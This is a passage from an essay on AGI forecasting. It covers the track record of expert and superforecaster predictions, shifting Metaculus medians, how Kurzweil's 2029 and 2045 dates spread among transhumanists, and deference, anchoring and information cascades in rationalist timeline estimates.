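| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four. Together they therefore count for little more than one result. If they had been independent, they would have favoured the experts by about 65 to 1.

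Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts and superforecasters scored similarly partly because the superforecasters expected less change, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

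Two simple rules did better than the individual forecasters. One assumed that nothing would change and the other continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about a standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat the trend rule. Many questions, however, concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

The participants also gave dates for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, but only nine of the experts specialised in AI. The AI experts' more accurate benchmark forecasts are not a strong reason to prefer 2046, because the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run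 risks.

The long-range answers were not very stable either. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, about 26 per cent of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, while about 38 per cent agreed that it would arise within fifty years, or by 2072. The two extra years can't explain much of that difference. The first question defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as much as that would, and the second left people to supply their own definition.

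### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results.

| Measure | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
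| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

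Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, which makes them far more optimistic about AI than most researchers. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains part of the error. But even if they had started from a better figure of $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. The disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, is largely about what the scores mean, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts from both of them would not settle it.

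### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and scored a wider set of forecasts over the eighteen months to October 2026. In that wider set, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred.

Todd's own forecasts soon proved too low. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent in September 2026. He also predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The AI Digest group, however, had forecast FrontierMath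 almost perfectly.

Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion that month.

The last comparison supports the scenario's critics less than it might seem to, because revenue was an exception. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario was therefore somewhat too optimistic, but more accurate than most people who thought it absurd.

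The biggest surprise was again in mathematics. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in 2026, about 28 years sooner. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He blames two mistakes for his slow forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would partly return to its earlier rate. He also misread low scores. If a system's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so AI can score very low on a benchmark shortly before mastering it.

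Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the verdict favors his own position. But most of the figures are easy to check, and he includes his own wrong predictions. He also notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Many people were too confident as well as wrong. The computer security researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90 per cent ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Both enthusiasts and sceptics gave ranges that were too narrow.

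### The moving dates on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and many articles have quoted their medians as "the" forecast. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier test. One system has to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of the SAT college-entrance exam and explore an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a harder test that includes expert questions, interview-level programming and assembling a physical model. Barnett's Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges can send images and audio files, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

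The median for the easier question started at 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about fifteen years, and then fell sharply in the spring of 2022. Alexander found that commenters credited the 2022 drop to papers from Google and DeepMind, although the papers mostly confirmed known trends. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed the median.

By October 2022 the medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. They continued to move, and not always closer:

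- **Weakly general AI:** the Metaculus median was 11 December 2026 in December 2024, and had slipped to May 2027 by July 2025 and to October 2027 by that October.
- **General AI:** the Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 eight months later. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki.

The forecast date for the harder question therefore moved back three and a half years in 2025, while AI was beating most forecasts of its benchmark scores. Eight months without AGI should have moved it back only slightly. Some of the change may have come from new participants, since the number of forecasters rose from about 1,500 to 1,800. Earlier participants may also have decided that benchmark scores were weaker evidence about AGI than they had thought.

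The rules add another delay, because both questions require one system to do everything and someone has to run the tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, noted that models had reportedly met three of the easier question's four conditions, leaving only the Atari game (Blockchain.News' *Metaculus Bet Update* (2026) reproduces his post). But he credited three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A company with a suitable model has little commercial reason to test it on a 1980s video game, so the forecast date partly reflects when someone will choose to do so.

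Nobody can score either median until the question resolves, but Metaculus has a decent record on shorter-term questions about AI. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both the full set and the AI questions, but their advantage was about 30 per cent smaller on the AI questions. That could mean AI is harder to predict, or that people asked harder questions about it.

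### Why the errors changed direction

The predicted AGI dates that have already passed were too early, while recent forecasts of measured progress were mostly too late. This is partly because different people made them. Catalogues of public predictions favour bold ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one was correct. The other four, including Elon Musk's and Dario Amodei's forecasts for 2025, were all too early. The forecasts of measured progress came from scored exercises, whose panels included many people who would never have announced a date.

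Selection can't fully explain the failed forecasts, though. The median date from the 1972 survey of computer scientists has also passed, so at least one broad group expected AGI too soon.

High benchmark scores are also easier to reach than AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, partly because developers optimise for them. Benchmark tasks also tend to be well defined. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI research, but its problems give quick feedback and don't involve the millions of lines of code that a real laboratory manages. Forecasters could therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still predict AGI too early.

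If that were the whole explanation, forecasts of AI's practical use should have been about right or too high. But revenue was nearly twice what even an optimistic group expected in 2025. The new mathematical proofs are also hard to dismiss as good test-taking, because nobody had an answer for the models to learn. However, AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, and a company can earn a lot from a system that still needs human supervision. The gap between scores and general ability is probably real, but smaller than sceptics thought.

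Todd's explanation, that progress sped up in 2024, fits his own misses from 2025 but not the 2022 survey, whose respondents failed to foresee what ChatGPT would do three months later. These errors and much older ones may both come from misjudging what the hardware of the time could support. Moravec argued that the pioneers of the 1960s expected human-level thought from machines that were far too weak. By 2022, developers could train language models on vastly more powerful computers, and most forecasters made the opposite mistake, underestimating how much that would achieve.

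This gives some reason to think that the AGI dates around 2050 from recent expert panels are too late, since similar forecasters have given dates that were too late on shorter-range questions. It doesn't give a correction to apply, because AI managed mathematics decades sooner than researchers expected but laundry-folding later than they expected, and nobody knows which of the two the remaining obstacles to AGI are more like.

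The first forecast from the 2022 tournament that concerns AGI itself comes due in 2030, when the organisers will check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and AI experts gave it 9 per cent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will provide almost no evidence for either group, favouring the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

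## How 2029 and 2045 spread among transhumanists

Transhumanists used Kurzweil's years, 2029 and 2045, as reference points long before anyone could check his predictions. They had favoured other years before his, and one well-known writer in the movement took a year as his name.

### FM-2030

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a novelist and the son of an Iranian diplomat, started writing and teaching about the future in the mid-1960s. His main theme was immortality, which he thought technology would soon make possible. His admirers called themselves Up-Wingers, after his 1973 manifesto. In about 1985 he settled on the name FM-2030. Tiven recounts in *The Future Takes Forever* that he had also considered FM 2020, FM 2050, FM 2121 and FM Positive. Thely year 2030 would be the hundredth anniversary of his birth, the name sounded good, and he wrote in a margin that 2030 "will be a magical time", but there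 is no sign that he calculated the year.

FM-2030's name came with a prediction about lifespan. Miami New Times' *His Name Is FM-2030* quotes him as saying that people still alive in 2030 would have "a very good chance" of living indefinitely. But in a lecture on longevity, he called it "an absolute guarantee" that anyone alive in fifty years would live forever.

Journalists who explained FM-2030's name tended to change or drop the prediction behind it. Los Angeles Times' *Are You Ready?* (1989) reported that he had chosen the name to symbolize "his confidence in the future", which no event could refute. He died of cancer in 2000, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation preserved his body in liquid nitrogen. SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020) reported that he was "scheduled to be woken up in 2030". Nobody knows how to revive a frozen person, so the magazine presumably took the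 date from his name.

FM-2030's year, 2030, is one year from Kurzweil's 2029, but no known document shows that Kurzweil took his year from FM-2030. Kurzweil was predicting human-level AI, while FM-2030 had chosen a year for living indefinitely. The two years are probably close by coincidence, although FM-2030 may have helped make living until about 2030 a familiar goal.

### The Extropians and 2035

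In the 1990s, much of the discussion of singularity dates took place among the Extropians, transhumanists who shared a mailing list and read *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. They got the idea of the singularity largely from Vernor Vinge, who wrote about it in *Omni* in January 1983. He presented a paper on it at a symposium in March 1993 and published a slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, according to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*.

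People often quoted Vinge's "within thirty years" together with his next sentence, "Shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended." In remarks archived by Elon University, he made a much more modest claim, which he called "very narrow" and which included no date. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon have machines that were smarter.

The Extropians' most popular year was 2035, and one of its main sources was Dani Eder, who posted an argument for it in the newsgroup sci.nanotech in May 1993. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), Eder's first ground was the usual projection of when computer hardware would match the power of the brain. The second was world population, which had grown faster and faster for thousands of years along a curve called a hyperbola. On this curve, one divided by the population falls in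 a straight line that reaches zero in about 2035, when the population would be infinite. Principia Cybernetica, a philosophy website, describes the same curve and warns that the extrapolation isn't realistic.

Eder knew that the population could not become infinite. He argued that something had to interrupt the trend by then, and he thought it might be the singularity. But the curve doesn't show a very exact year or what the interruption would be, and a falling birth rate could also interrupt it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter to a computing magazine in which he said that population would reach infinity in 2029. He raised this date, which is unrelated to Kurzweil's 2029, as an example of one that people easily confused with the rise of superhuman intelligence.

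The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions made 2035 close to an official answer. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, called it "the most common guess" for the near edge of the singularity. Their calculation went like this:

1. The brain handles about 10^17 bits per second.
2. A computer chip of 1998 handled about 2 × 10^10.
3. An employer could buy about 100 computers for the cost of hiring one engineer, which left a gap of about 50,000 times.
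4. With a doubling every two years, computers would close the gap in about 32 years.

Thirty-two years from 1998 is 2030, but the answer still gave 2035. Someone seems to have updated the computers in the calculation but not the year. Either way, readers who repeated 2035 weren't repeating the result of the calculation printed beneath it.

The same FAQ gave two definitions of the singularity. Eder's was the moment when technology advances fastest, which happens once. The other, which the FAQ credited to Vinge, was the point beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The FAQ noted that this point should recede as time passes, like a horizon, so it can't have a fixed date.

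On Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who later worked at Oxford University, collected links to Eder, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the FAQ. He warned readers that the word "singularity" had "no clear definition". The warning spread too, since C2 Wiki's *The Singularity* has nearly the same paragraph. More than a decade after Eder's post, there were enough definitions for Sandberg to review them in an academic paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

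Citations show how 2035 spread from one writer to another. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted Yudkowsky as expecting computers to match humans "at around 2035" if progress continued at its old rate. A Czech essay by Eliáš (1999), *Singularita*, cited Yudkowsky for 2035 as the year of the singularity itself. Eliáš also cited Eder, who had relied on both a population curve and the growth of hardware, but mentioned only the population curve, so his readers would have thought that two unrelated methods agreed on the year. Eliáš did keep Vinge's full range of 2005 to 2030 and his phrase about being surprised.

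### Doubts on the mailing list

Some extropians questioned the predicted dates. In 1997 Yudkowsky used what he called his "oddest calculating method yet" to suggest that the expected year of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995. If it kept moving a year earlier every year, it would match the current year in 2008. Finney (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035, or had even heard of the singularity. In his experience, it always stayed 20 to 30 years away. He thought people placed wonders that far ahead because they could make reasonable guesses about the next ten years but had no idea what would happen after twenty.

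Another message in the thread recalled a warning from 1961, when G. Harry Stine extrapolated the record of human travel speeds and found that they would become infinite in 1982. In a discussion of trend curves the year after that thread, one contributor conceded that "this is just playing with numbers" but still found it interesting.

Robin Hanson tried to make the debate more rigorous. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, got comments from 13, and then opened the discussion to the whole list for two weeks in September 1998. His own paper that year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used historical growth rates to suggest that the economy might enter a much faster mode of growth in "roughly another century and a half", or around 2150.

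By 2000 Yudkowsky was calling the 2035 projection "now obsolete, on both counts", meaning its estimates of the brain and of hardware growth. He had been one of the best-known supporters of 2035, then the most common year in the movement, and he rejected it just after Kurzweil published a different year.

### From a chapter to a headline

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 1999, the year it was published, and in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, as Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* notes. This format called for single years, and Kurzweil's earlier prediction was a range, 2020 to 2070. He had no calculation that produced 2029 exactly, and the layout of the book may explain the final digit. If he had published it two years later with the same spacing, the chapter would have been about 2031. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that he could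 tell 2029 from 2031 thirty years ahead.

In February 2001, Molloy (2001) copied the whole précis of Kurzweil's next book from Kurzweil's website to the Extropians' mailing list, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it should "disappear from the Net". Members therefore received Kurzweil's reasoning along with his conclusions. A collection of Kurzweil's writings includes Vinge's essay, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, so his readers could find both men's dates in one place.

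Interviews passed on predictions less faithfully. In *Singularity FAQ for Dummies*, an enthusiast's guide, jwbats (2005) complained that people often told interviewers what would be possible "by year xxxx" without explaining how. Readers then argued about the claim in forums without knowing its basis.

The dates reached an audience every year at the Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute organised. More than 800 people attended the fourth summit in New York in October 2009, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Two hedge-fund managers flew in from London because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. In the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) reported that Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, while others said the singularity wouldn't occur for another 40 to 100 years.

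Her comparison set Kurzweil's date for human-level AI against the others' dates for the singularity, which made him look far more extreme than them. His own singularity date was 36 years away, only four years before the start of their range.

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, taught executives about exponential technology. It charged $15,000 for nine days and $25,000 for a ten-week graduate programme, according to IEEE Spectrum. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns readers not to rely on the university for a definition of the Singularity. Its course themes included using exponential technologies "to solve global grand challenges", a goal people can pursue without superhuman machines. The university kept Kurzweil's terms in use, but a graduate could leave with only a vague idea of what he predicted for 2045.

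Newspapers have reported the 2029 date since at least 2008, when Kurzweil spoke at a large scientific meeting in Boston. In 2026 the Greek newspaper To Vima wrote that his prediction was coming true "with mathematical precision". It gave the year correctly but garbled the reasoning, describing his law of accelerating returns as a doubling of technological power "roughly every two decades". At that rate, technology would not even have tripled in power between 1999 and 2029, and nobody would have predicted human-level AI from such slow growth.

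To Vima also cited Kurzweil's job at Google as a sign that he was helping to build the future he had predicted. He had published the 2029 date thirteen years before he joined the company in 2012, but a reader who sees it described as a Google engineer's forecast could easily think it came from Google's research. His 2024 book repeated both 2029 and 2045, under a title that echoed his 2005 book's.

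### How 86 per cent lost its source

The claim that 86 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions came true has usually appeared alongside the 2029 date. The figure was originally Kurzweil's own grade for 147 predictions about a single year, 2009, but it lost that context as people repeated it.

Peter Diamandis, the other founder of Singularity University, copied Kurzweil's totals accurately. But he described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", which made a score for predictions about a single year look like a score for Kurzweil's whole career. He did not say in that sentence that Kurzweil had done the grading. He also explained "essentially correct" as "off by a year or two", though Kurzweil had earlier allowed an error of a few years.

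Luu, the blogger whose own check produced a score of 7 per cent, quotes Diamandis's sentence and the headline "A Google Exec Just Claimed The Singularity Will Happen by 2029". The article opened by crediting Kurzweil with "a high-hitting track record for accurate predictions" and cited Wikipedia's list of his predictions as evidence. Kurzweil had graded a different set, so readers could not use the list to check the 86 per cent figure. The headline also gave the wrong year for the singularity, which Kurzweil had predicted for 2045, by using his date for human-level AI.

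| Version | What it covered | What had gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's report, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | An outside grader |
| Diamandis | Predictions "since the 1990's" | The single year, and who did the grading |
| The "Google Exec" article | His whole "track record" | The difference between AGI and the singularity |

According to Luu, this claim "seems to be the source" for other people who credit Kurzweil with high accuracy. That is plausible because the wording is distinctive, but nobody has traced all the copies, and some could have come straight from Kurzweil's report. Critics also helped to publicise his grades. IEEE Spectrum attacked his earlier figure of 94 per cent in print before he had released the analysis behind it.

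### How 2045 came to mean immortality

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, contained both years, so people who cited it could choose between them. AI Impacts lists the book under 2029 in its collection of dates for human-level AI. Its *List of published analyses of time to human level AI* instead gives Kurzweil's 2045, his date for the singularity, when summarizing the book. Both entries match the book, but a reader who saw only one would get a different forecast from a reader who saw only the other.

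Some sources kept Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, which compares machine intelligence with all human brainpower combined. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, includes his statement that earlier advances "will not represent the Singularity". But the definition is awkward to fit in a headline, and most people would find it hard to picture.

The title of *Time* magazine's February 2011 cover story announced 2045 as the year man becomes immortal. The article's text, which a blog copied as *2045 year man becomes immortal* (2012), was more careful than the title and gave Kurzweil's dates correctly, with human-level computers at the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. It also reported that Kurzweil's father had died of heart disease at 58, that Kurzweil had developed diabetes at 35, and that he took up to 200 pills and supplements a day.

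The same year, the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative to move human minds into artificial bodies, in stages, by 2045. Kurzweil had used the year in a forecast about the total power of computers, but Itskov made it the deadline for a project, which can motivate even people who doubt the forecast. He very likely took the year from Kurzweil, who had made it famous, though the name alone doesn't prove it.

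Opponents also repeated 2045, so people who had never read Kurzweil could learn his date from an article disputing it. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that superhuman AI would not bring about a singularity by 2045.

The 2045 date also made other forecasts look more different from Kurzweil's than they were. *The Singularity*, from the transhumanist think tank IEET, contrasts Kurzweil's date of "around 2045" with Vinge's, which it shortens to "some time before 2030". Vinge was predicting the first superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, within Vinge's range. Most of the gap of at least fifteen years arises because Kurzweil reserved the word "singularity" for something much bigger.

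### Why these years outlasted 2035

The year 2035 is a rough comparison for 2029, because it also came from extending a trend in computer hardware until it matched the power of the brain, and it was popular with the same people. But nobody wrote a bestseller about 2035 or founded a university to teach it, and its supporters revised it. Yudkowsky had backed 2035, 2021 and 2008 in various arguments within a few years, so anyone quoting him had to check his current view. Kurzweil still predicted 2029 in 2024, as he had in 2005, so people could keep quoting the same year.

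Updating a forecast is good practice, but it makes the forecast harder to pass on. A single year is also easier to remember than Vinge's 25-year range, and a book gives people a source to cite for the year.

Kurzweil's readers could also use the years to judge whether they could expect to survive. In his 2001 essay, which Luu quotes, Kurzweil wrote that "most of you" were likely to be around to see the singularity. He predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so someone who lived until then might never die of old age. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected medicine to reach that rate by 2029. In fifteen years, his date for longevity had moved eighteen years later, to the same year as his unchanged date for AI.

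This gave 2029 a second meaning, much closer to the one FM-2030 had given his name. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil also hopes to talk to an AI re-creation of his father. To someone who wants to live for ever or see a dead parent again, the date matters personally, unlike a forecast of chip prices. That could explain why people remembered the date, but it doesn't show that fear of death produced it. Forecasters in general don't tend to predict that AI will arrive at the end of their own lives.

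This evidence doesn't establish whether Kurzweil's fame, books, institutions or consistency mattered most. He was already a famous inventor with a National Medal of Technology, and journalists might have quoted whatever year he chose. The comparison with 2035 can't separate these factors because Eder had none of them.

### How many people accepted them

Nobody seems to have measured how many transhumanists got their dates from Kurzweil. The 2007 Klein poll, listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, had 888 participants, apparently people interested in futurism, and its median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. Kurzweil's influence could explain those dates, but so could reading Moravec or picking a time a few decades away. To measure his influence, a poll would have to ask respondents where they got their date, and preferably ask them again after they had read Kurzweil's book.

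The best direct evidence comes from individuals' own accounts. Shane Legg traces his forecast to Kurzweil's 1999 book, but he worked out the dates himself, and his mean of 2028 was one year earlier than Kurzweil's 2029. He seems to have taken Kurzweil's argument but not his year. Molloy's post shows that Extropians received Kurzweil's text but doesn't show whether they believed it.

Many people in and around the movement questioned Kurzweil's forecasts. In 2010 Michael Anissimov listed seven of his apparent failures. Anissimov seems to have admired Kurzweil but wrote that he hadn't seen him "straight-up admit that he was wrong". The Singularity Summit also included a talk on AI predictions, and the Uehiro Centre's *Singularity Summit*, in its summary of the talk, calls the dates in the literature "as confident as they are contradictory".

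More recently, some transhumanists have decided that Kurzweil's dates are too late. Clark (2025), in *When will the singularity happen?*, a post to the Extropians' present-day mailing list and other groups, quoted the heads of AI companies and concluded that Kurzweil was "way too conservative". He wrote that Kurzweil's date was 2039, "recently modified" from 2045, but he cited no source for the change, and Kurzweil's 2024 book had kept 2045. Russell Standish, a programmer, replied that Kurzweil's date was probably more accurate than Sam Altman's claims, so he and Clark were both still judging other predictions against Kurzweil's.

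By the following April, Clark was following a different forecast, *AI 2027*. In *Human extinction outlook*, Clark (2026) told the same list that its date for "the Singularity" had moved from late 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If he reported this correctly, Kurzweil's 2029 is near the middle of the new range, but the range is for the singularity, which Kurzweil predicted for about sixteen years later, in 2045.

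## How AGI dates spread among rationalists and AI safety researchers

Rationalists have kept better records of their own predicted dates than transhumanists did. Between 2009 and 2023, members of LessWrong ran ten surveys of the site's readers, and some included a question about what year the singularity would occur. *2011 Survey Results* reports the largest of the three surveys below, which had 1,090 respondents.

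| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Middle half of answers | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | Not given | 58 years |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 | 69 years |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 | 17 years |

Rationalists had not adopted Kurzweil's 2045 by 2011. *Time* put 2045 on its cover that February, but about three quarters of the people who gave a date in LessWrong's 2011 survey chose 2050 or later. The median date was 13 years later than in the 2009 survey, but more than six times as many people responded, so the change could have come from a different mix of respondents.

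The 2023 median was forty years earlier than the 2011 median, but the respondents were largely different people. Only about one in six of the 2023 respondents had found the community more than ten years before. The surveys therefore can't show whether readers changed their minds or newcomers arrived with earlier dates. The 2023 respondents gave a median of 2030 for AI doing the intellectual tasks of human experts. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2047 for HLMI, which also includes physical tasks.

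A smaller survey in February 2026 covered people closer to the centre of AI safety. Its 59 respondents were due to attend a summit on existential risk, and many were leaders in the field. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

### Whom people defer to

Deference means adopting someone else's estimate because you trust them. This is often sensible, since few people have time to build their own model of AI progress, but it causes trouble when people don't mention that they borrowed the date. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent when they all came from the same ten or so forecasters.

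Counting repeated opinions as independent evidence can lead to a huge error. Suppose one forecaster has evidence that favours an early date by two to one, and nine friends repeat her conclusion. A listener who takes them for ten independent experts will multiply ten factors of two and conclude that the evidence favours an early date by 1,024 to 1, when it still favours it by only two to one. Clarke suggested that people describe their sources openly, for example by saying that they had put their own numbers into Cotra's biological-anchors model after half an hour's thought.

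In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum told Clarke whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AGI timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent view. Respondents deferred to Metaculus less, and named a wider range of people, than the organisers had expected. The organisers suspected that some of those people deferred to the more popular ones, so there could be fewer original sources than names.

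The survey probably overstates how many people had formed their own view of when AGI will arrive. Anyone could take part, and people with their own view had more reason to, because that community admires having one. The line between holding an independent view and deferring to someone else is also vague. Someone who spent half an hour with Cotra's model could honestly give either answer.

People who deferred to Cotra and adopted her model's median of about 2050 got a date that was too late, because the model underestimated algorithmic progress.

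### Anchoring on a published number

Anchoring is less deliberate than deference. People shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, whether or not they trust its source. The organiser of the 2011 LessWrong survey worried about this because an earlier question about catastrophic risks had mentioned the year 2100. After 104 people had answered, he changed the order of the questions. He found no significant difference between the answers given before and after, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the one anchoring would produce.

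That is weak evidence against anchoring. He used a t-test, which compares averages, and he had called the average for this question useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. Unless he removed those answers first, the test could easily have missed an effect of ten or twenty years. The 2023 experiment with AI researchers was much stronger. The combined date differed by 17 years depending on whether the question supplied years or probabilities, although neither version mentioned anyone's forecast.

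The clearest evidence that rationalists anchor on published forecasts is a comment in the discussion of Clarke's survey. The commenter said that even the views they considered independent were heavily influenced by Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Daniel Kokotajlo's five to seven years, and that they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it shows why asking people whether they defer will miss some of it.

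### How a cascade can go wrong

In an information cascade, each person follows earlier public guesses, and private evidence stops being revealed. This can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and the two dates seem equally likely at first. Each forecaster has some private evidence, which points to the right date two times in three. They announce their dates one after another:

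1. The first forecaster names the date her evidence supports.
2. The second has his own evidence and her announcement. If they conflict, they cancel out, and he goes with his own evidence.
3. If the first two name the same date, the third should follow them. Each announcement favours that date by two to one, which makes four to one together. Contrary evidence of her own would reduce the odds only to two to one.
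4. The fourth forecaster learns nothing from the third, who would have named that date anyway. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The first two people are both right 4 times in 9 and both wrong 1 time in 9. The other 4 times they disagree, so their evidence cancels and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. A cascade therefore forms on the wrong date one time in five. This chance stays the same however many people join, because their agreement rests on the evidence of only two. If 101 people had written down their dates before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

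Such a cascade is also easy to break. Two new pieces of public evidence against the date, each as strong as one forecaster's private evidence, would bring the odds back to even. So a community that often changes its date could still be moving from one cascade to another.

Real forecasters can reveal more about their evidence than the ones in the example. If someone moves her forecast from 2040 only to 2037 after reading a colleague's forecast of 2030, others can see that her own evidence points to a later date than his. She would reveal even more by giving a full probability distribution. The model fits best when people choose between only two statements, such as that they have "short timelines" or "long" ones. It fits the 2023 survey badly because the middle half of the answers covered 27 years.

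### Where 2027 came from

The year 2027 is a better test, because the forecasters who made it famous recorded their dates and often their reasons. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, started thinking about AGI in about 2013. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses his Metaculus forecasts to estimate his median date for AGI, which was very roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave an even chance that a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, would arrive by 2030.

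In August 2021, when his median was about 2029, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Scott Alexander, the blogger who re-examined Cotra's model, later praised its accuracy in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He also listed mistakes, including a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came and US chip export limits that came almost two years earlier than in the story. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Still, the story appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and it gave people a reason to trust Kokotajlo.

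OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and by that December his median estimate for AGI was 2027, more than two years before he made the date famous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in 2024, had also worked at OpenAI. The two men could have influenced each other, seen the same unreleased work, or both.

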